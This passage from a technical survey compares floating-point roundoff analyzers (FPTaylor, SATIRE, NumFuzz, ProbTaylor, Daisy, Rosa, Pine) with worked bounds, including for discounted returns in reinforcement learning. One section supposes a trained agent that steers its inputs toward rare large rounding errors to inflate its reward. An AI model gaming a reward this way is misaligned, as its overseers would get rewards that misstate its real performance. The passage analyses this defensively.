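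The settings can matter as much as the choice of tool. On the benchmark *t*/(*t* + 1), FPTaylor gave an error bound of 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ with its finer model and 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ with its standard one. Real2Float gave 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁶, much closer to the finer model's bound. The standard setup used in these tests assumes the same rounding error, here 512*u*, for every input in the range. That is right for the largest *t* but far too large near zero, where the formula is most sensitive to *t*.

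FPTaylor's developers ran this comparison. *Certified Roundoff Error Bounds Using Semidefinite Programming*, an earlier paper by Real2Float's developers, reports that Real2Float gave the tighter bound for 23% of programs and was faster for 66%. On a 15-operation polynomial, Real2Float found a bound of 760*u* in 0.15 seconds. FPTaylor took 28 times as long to find 721*u*, and 37 times as long to find 528*u* with its finer model. FPTaylor usually gave tighter bounds in both comparisons. The speed results differ, probably in part because FPTaylor had a new optimizer by 2018.

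### Limits of FPTaylor

FPTaylor analyzes straight-line code, which has no loops or conditionals. The user must give a range for every input. To handle a conditional, the user can write a separate input file for each possible combination of branches taken in real and floating-point arithmetic, then take the largest error. Solovyev and colleagues tried this on a small example and got a bound of 5.8 × 10⁻¹², compared with 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ from Rosa and no finite bound from Fluctuat. Loops need other methods, which the next section covers.

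FPTaylor checks for overflow and division by zero with simple intervals before it begins the expansion, but Solovyev and colleagues say that it doesn't check all run-time errors accurately. A tool such as Astrée is better suited to proving that code raises no exceptions.

FPTaylor also has trouble with long formulas. Only one of the 24 formulas has more than 50 operations. In *An Abstraction-guided Approach to Scalable and Rigorous Floating-Point Error Analysis*, Das, Briggs and colleagues (2020) tried FPTaylor on ten time steps of a simulation of heat flowing along a rod, 442 operations in total. FPTaylor took about eight hours to write out the error formula, which the optimizer then couldn't handle.

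The formula grows this fast because FPTaylor repeats an operation's error term for every route by which the operation's result can affect the answer. If each value feeds into two operations in the next layer, there are 1,024 routes after ten layers and over a million after twenty.

### SATIRE: millions of operations, a weaker guarantee

SATIRE, also from Utah, works backward from the answer. At each operation, it adds up the effects along all paths to the answer, then multiplies the total by that operation's error once. If the formula is still too large, SATIRE replaces part of it with a new variable that has a fixed range and error. This shortens the formula but loses any correlation between that part and the rest.

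Das and colleagues compared SATIRE's bounds with the largest error they saw in a million random runs:

| Calculation | Operations | Time | SATIRE's bound | Largest error seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat flow, 10 steps | 442 | 2.1 s | 6.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Lorenz system, 20 steps | 307 | 284 s | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Fourier transform, 1,024 points | 43,000 | 180 s | 7.8 × 10⁻¹³ | 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

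The Lorenz system, a standard example of chaotic motion, has the fewest operations but took the longest. It multiplies its variables together, whereas the other two only add them and multiply them by constants. A simulator with many joints and contacts is more like the Lorenz system in this respect, so the number of operations alone is a poor guide to whether SATIRE could analyze it. *SATIRE* (Tirpankar, Das and Gopalakrishnan, 2025) reports that the tool's current version can handle about 4 million operations in an hour on a desktop computer, but that this depends on the formula.

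Das and colleagues also report tighter bounds than FPTaylor's on most of FPTaylor's own examples, partly because SATIRE expands each formula before optimizing it. For *x* between −1 and 5, interval arithmetic gives a range of −25 to 125 for *x*·*x*·*x*, but −1 to 125 for *x*³. On one benchmark, this kind of rewriting cut the bound from 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ to 9.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Other parts of the comparison are less convincing. For the jet-engine benchmark, it lists FPTaylor's bound as 7.1 × 10⁻⁸, more than 6,000 times the one Solovyev and colleagues published, so the two teams probably used different settings or input ranges.

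SATIRE's guarantee is weaker because it leaves out *M*. It also ignores infinities, NaN and the extra error of results very close to zero. Tirpankar and colleagues wrongly justify dropping the second-order terms by saying they are about as small as the tiniest single-precision numbers, below 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸. In single precision, *u*² is 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ and may have a large coefficient. Das and colleagues offer better evidence. They switched off the second-order terms in FPTaylor, ran it on its own benchmarks and got exactly the same bounds.

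We can still construct a case where the missing terms matter. Suppose a single-precision program computes

1/((*x* + 1.5) − *x*)

for *x* = 8,388,609. Numbers of this size are 1 apart, so the program rounds *x* + 1.5 to 8,388,610, gets a difference of 1 and returns 1. The exact answer is 2/3, so the error is 0.333, but the first-order bound is only 0.222. FPTaylor's *M* would cover the difference. In practice, a bound of 0.222 on an answer of 0.667 should already alarm the programmer, and second-order terms usually matter only when the first-order bound is as bad as this.

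The 2025 version of SATIRE also analyzes conditionals. In one example, the program returns 0.1*x*₁ if *x*₁² + *x*₂² is at most 10 and 0.2*x*₂ otherwise, with both inputs between 0.1 and 5. SATIRE reports a roundoff bound of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ and, separately, a jump of 0.99 if rounding makes the program take the wrong branch. That jump is too large because it comes from *x*₁ = 0.1 and *x*₂ = 5, where the sum of squares is about 25 and rounding can't change the branch. On the boundary, the two branches differ by at most 0.62.

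### Function calls and error types

Large programs consist of functions, and an analyzer can save work by examining each function once. Abbasi and Darulova extended the Taylor method in this direction in 2023, under the title *Modular Optimization-Based Roundoff Error Analysis of Floating-Point Programs*. Tutorial slides from the KeY Project (2023) introduce the underlying calculation with the function *y*² + *z*², whose inputs may already contain errors *u*_y and *u*_z. To first order, the error in the result is at most

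2|*y*|*u*_y + 2|*z*|*u*_z + 2(*y*² + *z*²)*u*

The first two terms pass on errors from the caller, and the last comes from the function's own three operations. With *y* between 10 and 20 and *z* between 20 and 80, as in the slides, the last term is at most 13,600*u*, or 1.5 × 10⁻¹² in double precision.

An analyzer could store only that number, but it would be too large for most calls. If one call uses *y* up to 12 and *z* up to 25, the formula gives 1,538*u*, about a ninth of that. Storing the formula and applying it to each call's ranges and errors is therefore better. A full analysis also needs a bound on the second-order terms for each function.

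NumFuzz puts the error bound into a function's type, the label that tells a compiler what kind of data the function accepts and returns. Kellison and Hsu (2024) describe it in *Numerical Fuzz* as the first type system to bound roundoff error. The type records how much the function can magnify an error in its input and how much rounding error it adds. Squaring a number doubles its relative error and adds *u*. A program that squares twice to compute *x*⁴ therefore has an error of *u* after the first step and 2*u* + *u* = 3*u* after the second.

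This bound requires no optimizer or input range, as long as no value overflows or gets too close to zero. Kellison and Hsu report that their prototype produces bounds competitive with those of existing tools, often runs much faster, and can handle larger programs.

The method has trouble with subtraction. NumFuzz's main application measures error as |ln(computed/exact)|, which is nearly the same as relative error when the error is small. A relative error of 0.01% in 1.001 becomes about 10% in 1.001 − 1, and it grows without limit as the two numbers get closer together. No fixed multiplier can bound this growth. The problem affects any reward based on the distance to a target, because computing that distance starts with a subtraction.

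### Bounds that hold with high probability

All the bounds so far cover the worst input in the range, even if it almost never occurs. *Probabilistic Floating-Point Round-Off Analysis via Concentration Inequalities* (Tao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) instead shows how to compute a threshold that the error stays below with a chosen probability, such as 99%. The user has to give a probability distribution for each input and assume that the inputs are independent. The paper's tool, ProbTaylor, starts from FPTaylor's expansion.

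One of their examples is *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₃ in single precision, with each input equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. The first-order error is at most

(|*x*₁*x*₂| + |*x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₃|)*u*

ProbTaylor replaces this with a slightly larger expression whose average is easier to calculate. Here that expression is *qu*, where *q* = 2|*x*₁||*x*₂| + |*x*₃|. Since *q* is at most 3, the guaranteed bound is 3*u*.

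The probability comes from Markov's inequality. If a quantity is never negative and has average *m*, its probability of reaching *a* is at most *m*/*a*. The average of *q* is 1, so it has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100, which is useless because we already know that *q* can't exceed 3. But the inequality also applies to powers of *q*, and high powers give much more weight to large values. Calculated by hand, the 99% threshold is 11.3*u* with the square and 2.62*u* with the 21st power, which is about the best this method can do here.

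The threshold is only 13% below the guaranteed bound because *q* often comes fairly close to its maximum. Probabilistic thresholds improve more on guaranteed bounds when the range is wide but extreme values are rare, as with the normally distributed errors in satellite positioning. Tao and colleagues report that ProbTaylor's thresholds are much tighter than FPTaylor's bounds when the inputs have a moderate range. ProbTaylor is also far faster than PAF, an earlier probabilistic tool that needed more than two hours on 18 processor cores for a formula with seven operations.

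### When an optimizer chooses the inputs

A 99% threshold applies only to the input distribution the user specified, and training changes that distribution. If training makes no combination of inputs more than ten times as likely, the chance of exceeding the threshold is at most 10%, but if some combinations become 100 times as likely, the bound rises to 100% and is useless. Increases of this size are realistic, as the estimate of how fast an exploit would spread through Feldt's population showed.

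The assumption of independence also fails, because a trained agent chooses its action based on its position and speed. In Tao and colleagues' example, an agent that learned to keep all three inputs close to 1 would keep *q* close to 3 at every step, above the 99% threshold.

Even without training, a 1% chance per step means we should expect up to ten errors above the threshold in an episode of 1,000 steps. An agent gains from these errors only if they raise its reward, and the difference between 2.62*u* and 3*u* is too small to give it a noticeable gain. The danger is in formulas whose rare errors are much larger than their usual ones, which are also the formulas where a probabilistic threshold looks most attractive.

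FPTaylor's bound covers every input in the range, including any the agent chooses, so it doesn't have this weakness. If that bound is too large to be useful, Panchekha's observation suggests evaluating the error formula at each state the agent reaches. The program could then reject a reward whose possible error is too large. The computed error would be an estimate unless the program also bounded the second-order terms and the rounding error from evaluating the formula. The program would also need a separate check for infinities and NaN.

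## Daisy and Rosa: rounding error that builds up in loops

Each pass of a loop starts with the error from the pass before and adds more. Rosa, a tool from the Swiss university EPFL, can bound the total error after any number of passes with a short formula. *Towards a Compiler for Reals* (Darulova and Kuncak, 2014) describes Rosa as a compiler. The programmer writes a calculation over the real numbers in a subset of Scala and states the acceptable error, and Rosa looks for a number format that is accurate enough. Daisy, Rosa's successor, offers more ways to analyze a single formula but no longer accepts loops.

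### Ranges first, errors second

*Daisy* (Darulova, Izycheva and colleagues, 2018) divides its main analysis into two stages. The range stage computes the range of every intermediate result as if the arithmetic were exact. The error stage uses these ranges to bound each new rounding error and to work out how much each operation magnifies the errors in its inputs.

*On Sound Relative Error Bounds for Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Izycheva and Darulova, 2017) points out that if you run a program in interval arithmetic, the width of the final interval is a valid bound on the error but far too large, because most of the width usually comes from the spread of the inputs.

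Take the formula *r* + 0.99*G*, with *r* between −1 and 1 and *G* between −100 and 100. If *r* and *G* contain no errors yet, the two stages give:

| Part of the formula | Exact range | Largest new error in the result |
|---|---|---|
| The stored constant 0.99 | 0.99 | 99*u* |
| 0.99*G* | −99 to 99 | 99*u* |
| *r* + 0.99*G* | −100 to 100 | 100*u* |

The constant 0.99 contributes error because binary arithmetic can't represent it exactly, and multiplying by *G* scales that error by up to 100. The total error is 298*u*, or 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ in double precision and 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ in single. If *G* already contains an error, 99% of that error also carries over to the result.

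Daisy also uses the ranges to find possible exceptions. It adds the error bound to an exact range to get the range of the floating-point values. It reports an error if that range goes beyond the largest number in the format, if a divisor's range includes zero, or if the argument of a square root can be negative.

Both tools can call an SMT solver to narrow a range that is too wide. For example, interval arithmetic put the denominator *x*² − *x* + 1 from the first section between −1 and 5. Rosa's method searches for the lower limit by repeated halving. The solver first finds that the expression can be below 2, then that it cannot be below 0.5. The lower limit is therefore at least 0.5, which removes the false warning of a division by zero.

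Daisy can still raise false alarms. *Combining Tools for Optimization and Analysis of Floating-Point Computations* (Becker, Panchekha and colleagues, 2018) used Daisy to check the output of Herbie, a tool that rewrites formulas to make them more accurate but gives no guarantee. Daisy proved bounds for 48 benchmarks and raised an alarm on 34. Some alarms were real, because Herbie had introduced a possible division by zero. Others were false, for example on *a*/(1 + *b*²), whose denominator is never below 1. Becker and colleagues found it hard to tell the real alarms from the false ones.

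### What Daisy accepts

The 2018 version of Daisy takes functions that each consist of one numerical expression, possibly with local variables. It accepts basic arithmetic, square roots and the functions sin, cos, tan, log and exp. One example, from Darulova and Volkova (2018), in *Sound Approximation of Programs with Elementary Functions*, computes a coordinate of the tip of a two-jointed robot arm:

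0.5 sin θ₁ + 2.5 sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

For angles between −3.14 and 3.14, Daisy bounds the roundoff error at 3.44 × 10⁻¹⁵ in double precision and 1.85 × 10⁻⁶ in single precision. A reward for reaching a target could use such a coordinate, but it usually also needs a condition for success, and the 2018 version of Daisy rejects conditionals, loops and arrays.

Rosa could handle conditionals. Darulova and Kuncak report error bounds of 0.0238 for Rosa and 0.0394 for Fluctuat on the square-root function whose two polynomials don't meet at 2.

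According to Gilot and colleagues, Daisy now also supports calls to non-recursive functions and some vector and matrix operations. Support for function calls comes from Abbasi and Darulova's 2023 modular analysis, described in the previous section. A companion paper from the same year, on programs that use functional data structures, extended the analysis to larger collections of numbers. Gilot and colleagues still do not list loops or conditionals among Daisy's features.

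### A bound for any number of passes

Rosa's formula for loops follows from splitting the error of one pass into two parts. Let *f* be the exact calculation in the loop's body and *f̃* the floating-point version. Before the pass, the exact value is *x* and the computed value is *x̃*. Adding and subtracting *f*(*x̃*) gives

|*f*(*x*) − *f̃*(*x̃*)| ≤ |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x̃*)| + |*f*(*x̃*) − *f̃*(*x̃*)|

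The first term on the right is the old error after exact arithmetic has magnified or reduced it. It is at most *K* times the old error, where *K* is the largest absolute value of the derivative of *f* over the range. The second term is the new rounding error, which is at most some number *s*. If the initial error is λ, the bounds develop like this:

1. After one pass, the error is at most *K*λ + *s*.
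2. The next pass multiplies all of this by *K* and adds *s*, which gives *K*²λ + *s*(1 + *K*).
3. After *n* passes, the error is at most *K*ⁿλ + *s*(1 + *K* + … + *K*ⁿ⁻¹).

If *K* isn't 1, the sum in brackets equals (*K*ⁿ − 1)/(*K* − 1). For loops with several variables, *K* becomes a matrix that shows how much an error in each variable can affect each of the others.

Rosa computes *K* and *s* only once, so analyzing a thousand iterations takes no longer than analyzing ten. It accepts a single loop with no nested loops or conditionals.

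### A discounted return

Reinforcement learning often judges an action by its discounted return, a sum of the rewards that follow in which later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has about 37% of its full weight. A program can compute the returns by starting at the last step and working backward:

*G* := *r* + 0.99*G*

Gilot and colleagues happened to draw a function of this kind, `compute_returns`, at random in their survey of GitHub code. Its simpler branch repeats this line:

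```
returns[step] = returns[step + 1] * gamma * masks[step + 1] + rewards[step];
```

Here `gamma` is the discount factor. An entry in `masks` is normally 1, but it is 0 where an episode ended, so that rewards from one episode don't count toward another.

None of the tools described so far can bound the roundoff error of this function as written. It is in C++ and works on tensors, which are arrays from the machine-learning library PyTorch. Astrée accepts C++ but does not bound roundoff error, and the tools that do bound it accept only other languages. Even if the function were translated into Scala, Daisy would reject the loop and the conditional around it. Before Rosa could analyze the translation, someone would have to remove the conditional, replace the tensors with ordinary numbers and state the ranges.

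The loop formula is easy to apply by hand, though. If every reward is between −1 and 1, the return stays within ±100, because 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. This is the calculation in the table above, so *s* is 298*u* and *K* is 0.99. Multiplying by a mask of 0 or 1 causes no rounding.

The sum 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … approaches 100, so the error never exceeds 100*s*, or 29,800*u*, however long the loop runs. This bound is 3.3 × 10⁻¹² in double precision and 0.0018 in single. Returns can be as large as 100, so an error of 0.0018 will often be harmless. But if two actions have returns that differ by only 0.001, the single-precision bound doesn't guarantee that the program will rank them correctly.

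The bound depends strongly on the discount factor:

| Discount factor | Largest return | Bound, double precision | Bound, single precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.000017 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0018 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.18 |

Each row allows returns ten times as large as the row above, which makes *s* about ten times as large. Old errors also take ten times as long to fade, so the bound grows by a factor of about 100. These bounds are for the worst case, where every rounding error has the same sign, but in practice many of the errors cancel.

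Without discounting, *K* is 1 and errors do not shrink over time. For a sum of 1,000 rewards between −1 and 1, the error bound is about 500,000*u*, or 0.03 in single precision, and it grows with the square of the number of rewards.

Gilot and colleagues remark that it is unclear how to find invariants for rounding errors in loops, because the worst-case bound grows with every pass. This is less of a problem for the discounted return, because the growth has a limit that we can calculate in advance.

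The formula doesn't cover NaN, and the masks don't stop it from spreading, because 0 times NaN is NaN. If one reward is NaN, the backward loop makes the return NaN at that step and at every earlier step in the same column of the array, including steps in earlier episodes. Setting the return to 0 at the end of an episode, instead of multiplying it by 0, would keep the NaN within its own episode.

### Loops that magnify errors

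In a simulation, one time step can make an existing error larger. If each step can magnify it by 1%, *K* is 1.01, and after 1,000 steps the sum in the formula is

(1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1)/0.01 ≈ 2.1 million

If each step adds a rounding error of 20*u*, the bound is still small in double precision, at 4.7 × 10⁻⁹, but it is about 2.5 in single precision. An error in the initial state would grow by a factor of about 21,000.

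Darulova and Kuncak tried the formula on three double-precision loops and compared it with Fluctuat, which had to unroll them. One loop simulates a pendulum, one computes a running average, and one simulates Jupiter's orbit.

| Loop | Passes | Rosa's bound | Time | Fluctuat's bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 50 | 2.21 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 8 s | 2.43 × 10⁻¹³ | 47 s |
| Pendulum | 100 | 8.82 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 8 s | infinite | – |
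| Pendulum | 500 | 6.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8 s | infinite | – |
| Pendulum | 1,000 | 3.89 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 s | infinite | – |
| Average | 100 | 3.21 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 s | 9.92 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 s |
| Average | 4,000 | 5.12 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 s | 1.06 × 10⁻⁸ | 734 s |
| Jupiter | 50 | 1.30 × 10⁻¹¹ | 794 s | infinite | – |
| Jupiter | 100 | 1.35 × 10⁻⁸ | 776 s | infinite | – |

Fluctuat's bound for the average is nearly 500 times tighter after 4,000 passes, but takes about 150 times as long to compute. Rosa computes a finite bound for the nonlinear simulations, while Fluctuat mostly does not. But Rosa's bound for Jupiter grows a thousandfold between steps 50 and 100. At that rate, it would reach about 0.015 by step 200.

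The pendulum's bound grows by about 2.2% per step, a rate that comes from the matrix *K*. The pendulum is 2 m long and the time step is 0.01 s. In one step, an error in the speed changes the angle by 0.01 times that error, and an error in the angle changes the speed by up to 0.049 times that error. Each error also carries over almost unchanged to the next step. Together, these give a growth factor of 1 + √(0.01 × 0.049), which is 1.022.

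This growth is mostly an artefact of the method. When a pendulum hangs near its lowest point, too large an angle makes gravity pull it back harder, so the effect on the speed is −0.049. With that minus sign, errors swing back and forth like the pendulum and hardly grow. Rosa keeps only the sizes of the effects, so it uses +0.049, which would be correct for a pendulum balanced upside down, where errors do grow exponentially. Intervals failed on Astrée's digital filters for a similar reason, and bounding the error with an ellipse instead of separate limits for each variable should help here too.

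These bounds compare the program with the same scheme in exact arithmetic, not with a real pendulum. Darulova and Kuncak show that the formula also covers method error if *s* includes the method error of one step, but Rosa doesn't compute that error. For the pendulum's scheme, it is very roughly the cube of the time step, or 10⁻⁶, which is far larger than the rounding error of one step in double precision.

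### The range has to come first

Both *K* and *s* depend on the range of the loop's variables, so the formula holds only if the values stay in that range on every pass. The user gives Rosa one range for the exact values and a slightly wider one for the floating-point values, and Rosa doesn't prove that the values stay within either.

The pendulum example shows the risk. Its stated range allows angles up to 2 radians and speeds up to 5 radians per second. If the pendulum starts at both limits, the program's own formula puts the angle at about 2.05 after one step, beyond even the wider limit of 2.01. Rosa's bounds therefore apply only to runs that stay in range. The Scala code that Rosa generates checks the stated input range at run time, which should stop a run that leaves it.

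We can supply the missing proof for the discounted return. If the computed return is within ±100.01, the next one is at most 1 + 0.99 × 100.01 = 100.0099 in magnitude, plus a rounding error of about 0.00002 in single precision. The result is still below 100.01, so ±100.01 is a loop invariant.

An analyzer like Astrée can find a range for this loop automatically, but the range may be wider. With the thresholds 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, it would settle on ±1,000, because rounding can push the return slightly above 100. That range is enough to rule out overflow, but a roundoff bound needs a tighter invariant, because ±1,000 makes *s* about ten times as large and raises the single-precision error bound from 0.0018 to 0.018.

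### Finding tight invariants

One option is to write the invariant by hand and check it with a tool. *Auto-active Verification of Floating-point Programs via Nonlinear Real Provers* (2022) does this for Heron's method, which finds the square root of *X* by repeatedly replacing an estimate *Y* with the average of *Y* and *X*/*Y*. The invariant limits the distance between *Y* and the true root after *i* passes. The limit includes 3·*i*·ε for rounding, a guess based on counting the operations, where ε is the rounding error allowed for one operation. The PropaFP tool then helps prove that the invariant holds at the start and that each pass preserves it. The simple count works because, near the true root, each pass almost eliminates earlier errors.

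Pine searches for invariants automatically. Izycheva, Darulova and Seidl, in *Counterexample- and Simulation-Guided Floating-Point Loop Invariant Synthesis* (2020), demonstrate it on a loop that starts with *x* and *y* between 0 and 0.1 and repeats two assignments:

*x* := *x* + 0.01(−2*x* − 3*y* + *x*²)

*y* := *y* + 0.01(*x* + *y*)

As with Astrée's digital filters, separate ranges for *x* and *y* can't form an invariant here, but an ellipse can. Pine looks for a suitable one as follows:

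1. It runs the loop 1,000 times from each of 100 random starting points and records all the values.
2. It fits a small ellipse around them, rounds the ellipse's coefficients and adds a range for each variable.
3. It asks the SMT solver Z3 for a point inside this set that one pass takes outside. For the first candidate, Z3 finds *x* = 0, *y* = −0.0542.
4. It adds this point and its mirror images in the ellipse, runs the loop from them, and fits a new ellipse.
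5. When Z3 finds no more such points, Pine adds the roundoff error of one pass to the loop and has Z3 check the set again.

After six rounds, Pine arrives at

−0.03*x* − 0.1*y* + 0.44*x*² + *xy* + 0.86*y*² ≤ 0.02

with *x* between −0.5 and 0.3 and *y* between −0.2 and 0.4. The random runs only suggest candidates. The guarantee comes from Z3 and the roundoff bound. Many different sets can work for the same loop, and SMT-LIB, a public collection of problems for such solvers, contains another Pine invariant for this one, with *x* between −0.5 and 0.2.

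Such an invariant also bounds the roundoff error directly. The exact and computed values of *x* both stay between −0.5 and 0.3, so they can never be more than 0.8 apart. This bound is loose for a short run, but Rosa's formula gives a looser one for a long run. By a rough calculation, the formula gives an error growth of 1.9% per pass for this loop, and its bound would exceed 0.8 before pass 2,000.

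On existing benchmarks, Izycheva and colleagues report that Pine's invariants enclose on average 12.4 times less volume than those of other tools, and that Pine also finds invariants for nonlinear loops where the other tools find none. But its search can fail even if an invariant exists. Pine accepts only loops whose assignments are polynomials, with at most one conditional around them and no loops inside. It therefore can't analyze a physics engine that solves for contact forces with an inner loop.

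*Invariant Generation for Floating-Point Programs via Constraint Solving* (2025) replaces the trial runs by writing the conditions for an invariant as polynomial constraints and solving for the coefficients. Giving every operation its own error variable would soon create too many unknowns, so the method uses FPTaylor's first-order expansion to replace these variables with a bound for a whole loop-free piece of code. One of its two algorithms still needs an initial range.

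## An N-body simulation: joining a whole-program analyzer to a kernel analyzer

Daisy needs a range for every input, but in a real program the surrounding code computes the inputs to a formula. Lohar, Jeangoudoux and colleagues (2021), in *A Two-Phase Approach for Conditional Floating-Point Verification*, used one tool to find these ranges and another to check the formula. Their main example is a 108-line C program that simulates three bodies moving under each other's gravity. They report that no available floating-point analyzer could determine whether the program could produce NaN, an infinity or a large rounding error.

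### Dividing by the cube of a distance

The program comes from Rosetta Code's *N-body problem*, a page that collects solutions to one programming task in many languages. At each time step, it goes through all pairs of bodies and adds the pull of body *j* to the acceleration of body *i*:

*a*ᵢ := *a*ᵢ + *G*·*m*ⱼ·(*p*ⱼ − *p*ᵢ) / |*p*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ|³

Here *p* is a position, *m* a mass and *G* the gravitational constant. The length of the vector *p*ⱼ − *p*ᵢ is the distance between the bodies, so dividing the vector by the cube of that distance gives a pull that falls with the square of the distance. This calculation is a numerical kernel, a small part of a program that does the main arithmetic. It has 22 operations and sits inside two loops and several function calls.

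In the sample data, *G* is 0.01 and the heaviest mass is 1, so *G*·*m* is at most 0.01. We can work out by hand which ranges are safe:

- If one body's *x* coordinate is between 0 and 1 and the other's is between 2 and 3, the distance is at least 1, and so is its cube. The kernel raises no exception as long as the other coordinates are of ordinary size.
- If both bodies can be anywhere in the same unit cube, the distance can be zero. The program then computes 0.01/0, which is infinity, and multiplies it by a difference of 0, which gives NaN.
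- With *G*·*m* = 0.01, the quotient overflows at distances below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰⁴, and the cube overflows above about 5.6 × 10¹⁰².

The program's collision rule doesn't prevent the NaN. If two bodies have exactly the same coordinates, the rule swaps their velocities but doesn't change their positions, so the next acceleration calculation still divides by zero. One step later, the NaN reaches the third body.

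A near miss raises no exception but can be just as damaging. Adjacent double-precision numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart. If two bodies have coordinates in that range and differ by this amount in one coordinate, the acceleration is about 8 × 10²⁹.

### What the existing tools could do

Lohar and colleagues collected 11 programs with 24 kernels and gave each tool an hour per program. They first removed features that most analyzers handle badly, such as dynamic memory allocation and file input, and set ranges for the program inputs by hand. Lohar (2023), in *Expanding the Horizons of Finite-Precision Analysis*, a dissertation that includes this study, gives more detail on how each tool did:

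| Tool | Result on the whole programs |
|---|---|
| Daisy, FPTaylor and similar tools | Accept only the kernels |
| Astrée | Ruled out NaN and infinity in two small programs and in two kernels of a third, with warnings for all other C programs |
| CBMC | Ruled them out in the same two small programs, ran out of time on the other C programs |
| Frama-C's deductive verifier | Needs annotations for every function and doesn't support functions such as sine |
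| KLEE-Float | Found no NaN or infinity in the time allowed |
| AFLGo | Found no NaN or infinity in the time allowed |
| S3FP | Needs a high-precision version of the program from the user |
| ATOMU | Gave no result in the time allowed |

CBMC is a bounded model checker. It unrolls each loop a fixed number of times, translates the program into a logical formula that describes every bit, and has a solver search for inputs that violate a condition. AFLGo is a fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on many generated inputs and checks for failures.

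For the N-body program, Astrée gave infinite ranges for the inputs of both kernels, probably because its ranges for the positions overlapped. It then could not rule out a distance of zero, so its range for the acceleration would be unbounded, as would its ranges for the positions after one step. Octagons made no noticeable difference on these programs, probably because so much of the arithmetic is nonlinear.

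Two details qualify this failure. The team ran Astrée with generic settings, whereas the A340 proof followed two years of adapting the tool to flight-control code. And AFLGo did find NaN or infinity in the gravity kernel under the wider input ranges the team first chose. The team then narrowed the ranges until AFLGo found neither, and no tool gave an answer for these narrower ranges.

### The two phases

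The method rests on a division of labour. A tool that finds ranges has to cope with the whole program but doesn't need to reason closely about rounding, and a tool that reasons about rounding has to cope only with the kernel. The user marks the kernels, and the analysis goes as follows:

1. Astrée analyzes the whole program and logs the range of each kernel input. If the ranges are finite and not too large, they go straight to step 3.
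2. Otherwise, a fuzzer runs the program repeatedly and records the smallest and largest value that each kernel input takes.
3. Daisy checks the kernel for exceptions over these ranges. The team also made it check for cancellation, the loss of accuracy when a program subtracts two nearly equal numbers.
4. If Daisy warns of NaN or infinity, CBMC searches the kernel for actual inputs that cause it.

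For step 2, the team wrote a fuzzer called Blossom. In its simple mode, it draws program inputs at random. Its guided mode does the same, but whenever an input widens a kernel's range, it also tries four more inputs close to that one and one drawn from the whole input range, so that the search doesn't get stuck in one place.

The cancellation check compares relative errors before and after each operation and warns if the error grows more than a thousandfold. Daisy's relative errors are only estimates here, because the true relative error is unbounded when a range includes zero. Passing the check therefore means that no operation in the kernel increases the estimated relative error more than a thousandfold, which is a weaker guarantee than a roundoff bound for the whole program.

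Someone still has to translate each kernel from C into Daisy's subset of Scala. Lohar and colleagues did this by hand but expected that a program could do it. Gilot and colleagues found in 2025 that most static analyzers for floating-point code still need such a translation.

### Results for 24 kernels

The time limit was one hour per program, with 50 minutes for computing the ranges and 10 for analyzing the kernels. The results got worse with less time but did not change with more.

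| Program | Task | Lines | Kernels | Finite ranges from Astrée | No NaN or infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arclength | Length of a curve | 31 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| linearSVC | Classifying irises | 32 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| raycasting | Finding whether a point is in a polygon | 94 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| nbody | Gravity | 108 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| pendulum | Balancing a pendulum upright | 141 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| fbench V2 | Lens design | 215 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
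| molecular | Moving particles | 323 | 3 | C++ | 2 |
| fbench V1 | Lens design, with its own sine and arctangent | 380 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| reactor | Neutron shielding | 467 | 3 | C++ | 2 |
| linpack | Linear equations | 544 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| lulesh | Fluid dynamics | 2,187 | 4 | C++ | 4 |

Daisy ruled out NaN and infinity in 16 of the 24 kernels, and large cancellation in 14 of those 16. Its cancellation warnings for the other two, in linearSVC and lulesh, were correct.

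Only 3 of the 16 results are sound, those for arclength, linearSVC and raycasting, because only there did the team use Astrée's ranges. Astrée had already cleared two of these programs without help. The third, arclength, shows what the combination can add. Astrée gave a warning inside the kernel but a finite range for its input, about 61,600 wide, and Daisy then cleared the kernel for that whole range. (Astrée's own proofs for two kernels of fbench V1 are also sound, but the count of three seems to leave them out.)

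Astrée found finite ranges for 7 of the 14 kernels in C. The version used in the study didn't accept C++, so the other ten kernels couldn't get a sound result. Astrée has supported C++ since November 2020, but Lohar's dissertation keeps the original results. The dissertation also says that the method handles programs of more than 2,000 lines, referring to lulesh, which was already part of the 2021 study. The lulesh kernels have up to 109 operations and lie six or seven function calls deep.

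Daisy could not clear eight kernels, including the gravity kernel, whose formula motivated the study. CBMC found a counterexample for each, and Lohar and colleagues read the code to see whether the program could really produce those inputs. In linpack, molecular and reactor, it could. In linpack, for example, a zero on the diagonal of the input matrix leads to a division by zero before the program reaches the kernel. The counterexample for the gravity kernel was a collision, which is a real danger for the formula, but the researchers ruled it out by their own judgement that the bodies would not collide from the chosen starting conditions.

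### What "conditional" means

Lohar and colleagues call their results conditional verification. Daisy proves that the kernel produces no NaN or infinity for any input in the recorded ranges. The results are conditional because they assume that the program never passes the kernel anything outside those ranges. For 13 of the 16 kernels, the only evidence for this assumption is that fuzzing found no counterexample.

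The proof still covers far more than the runs, since it includes every value between the recorded extremes. This can also cause false alarms, because the fuzzer records each coordinate separately. If two bodies pass through the same region at different times, the recorded ranges allow them to be there at the same time.

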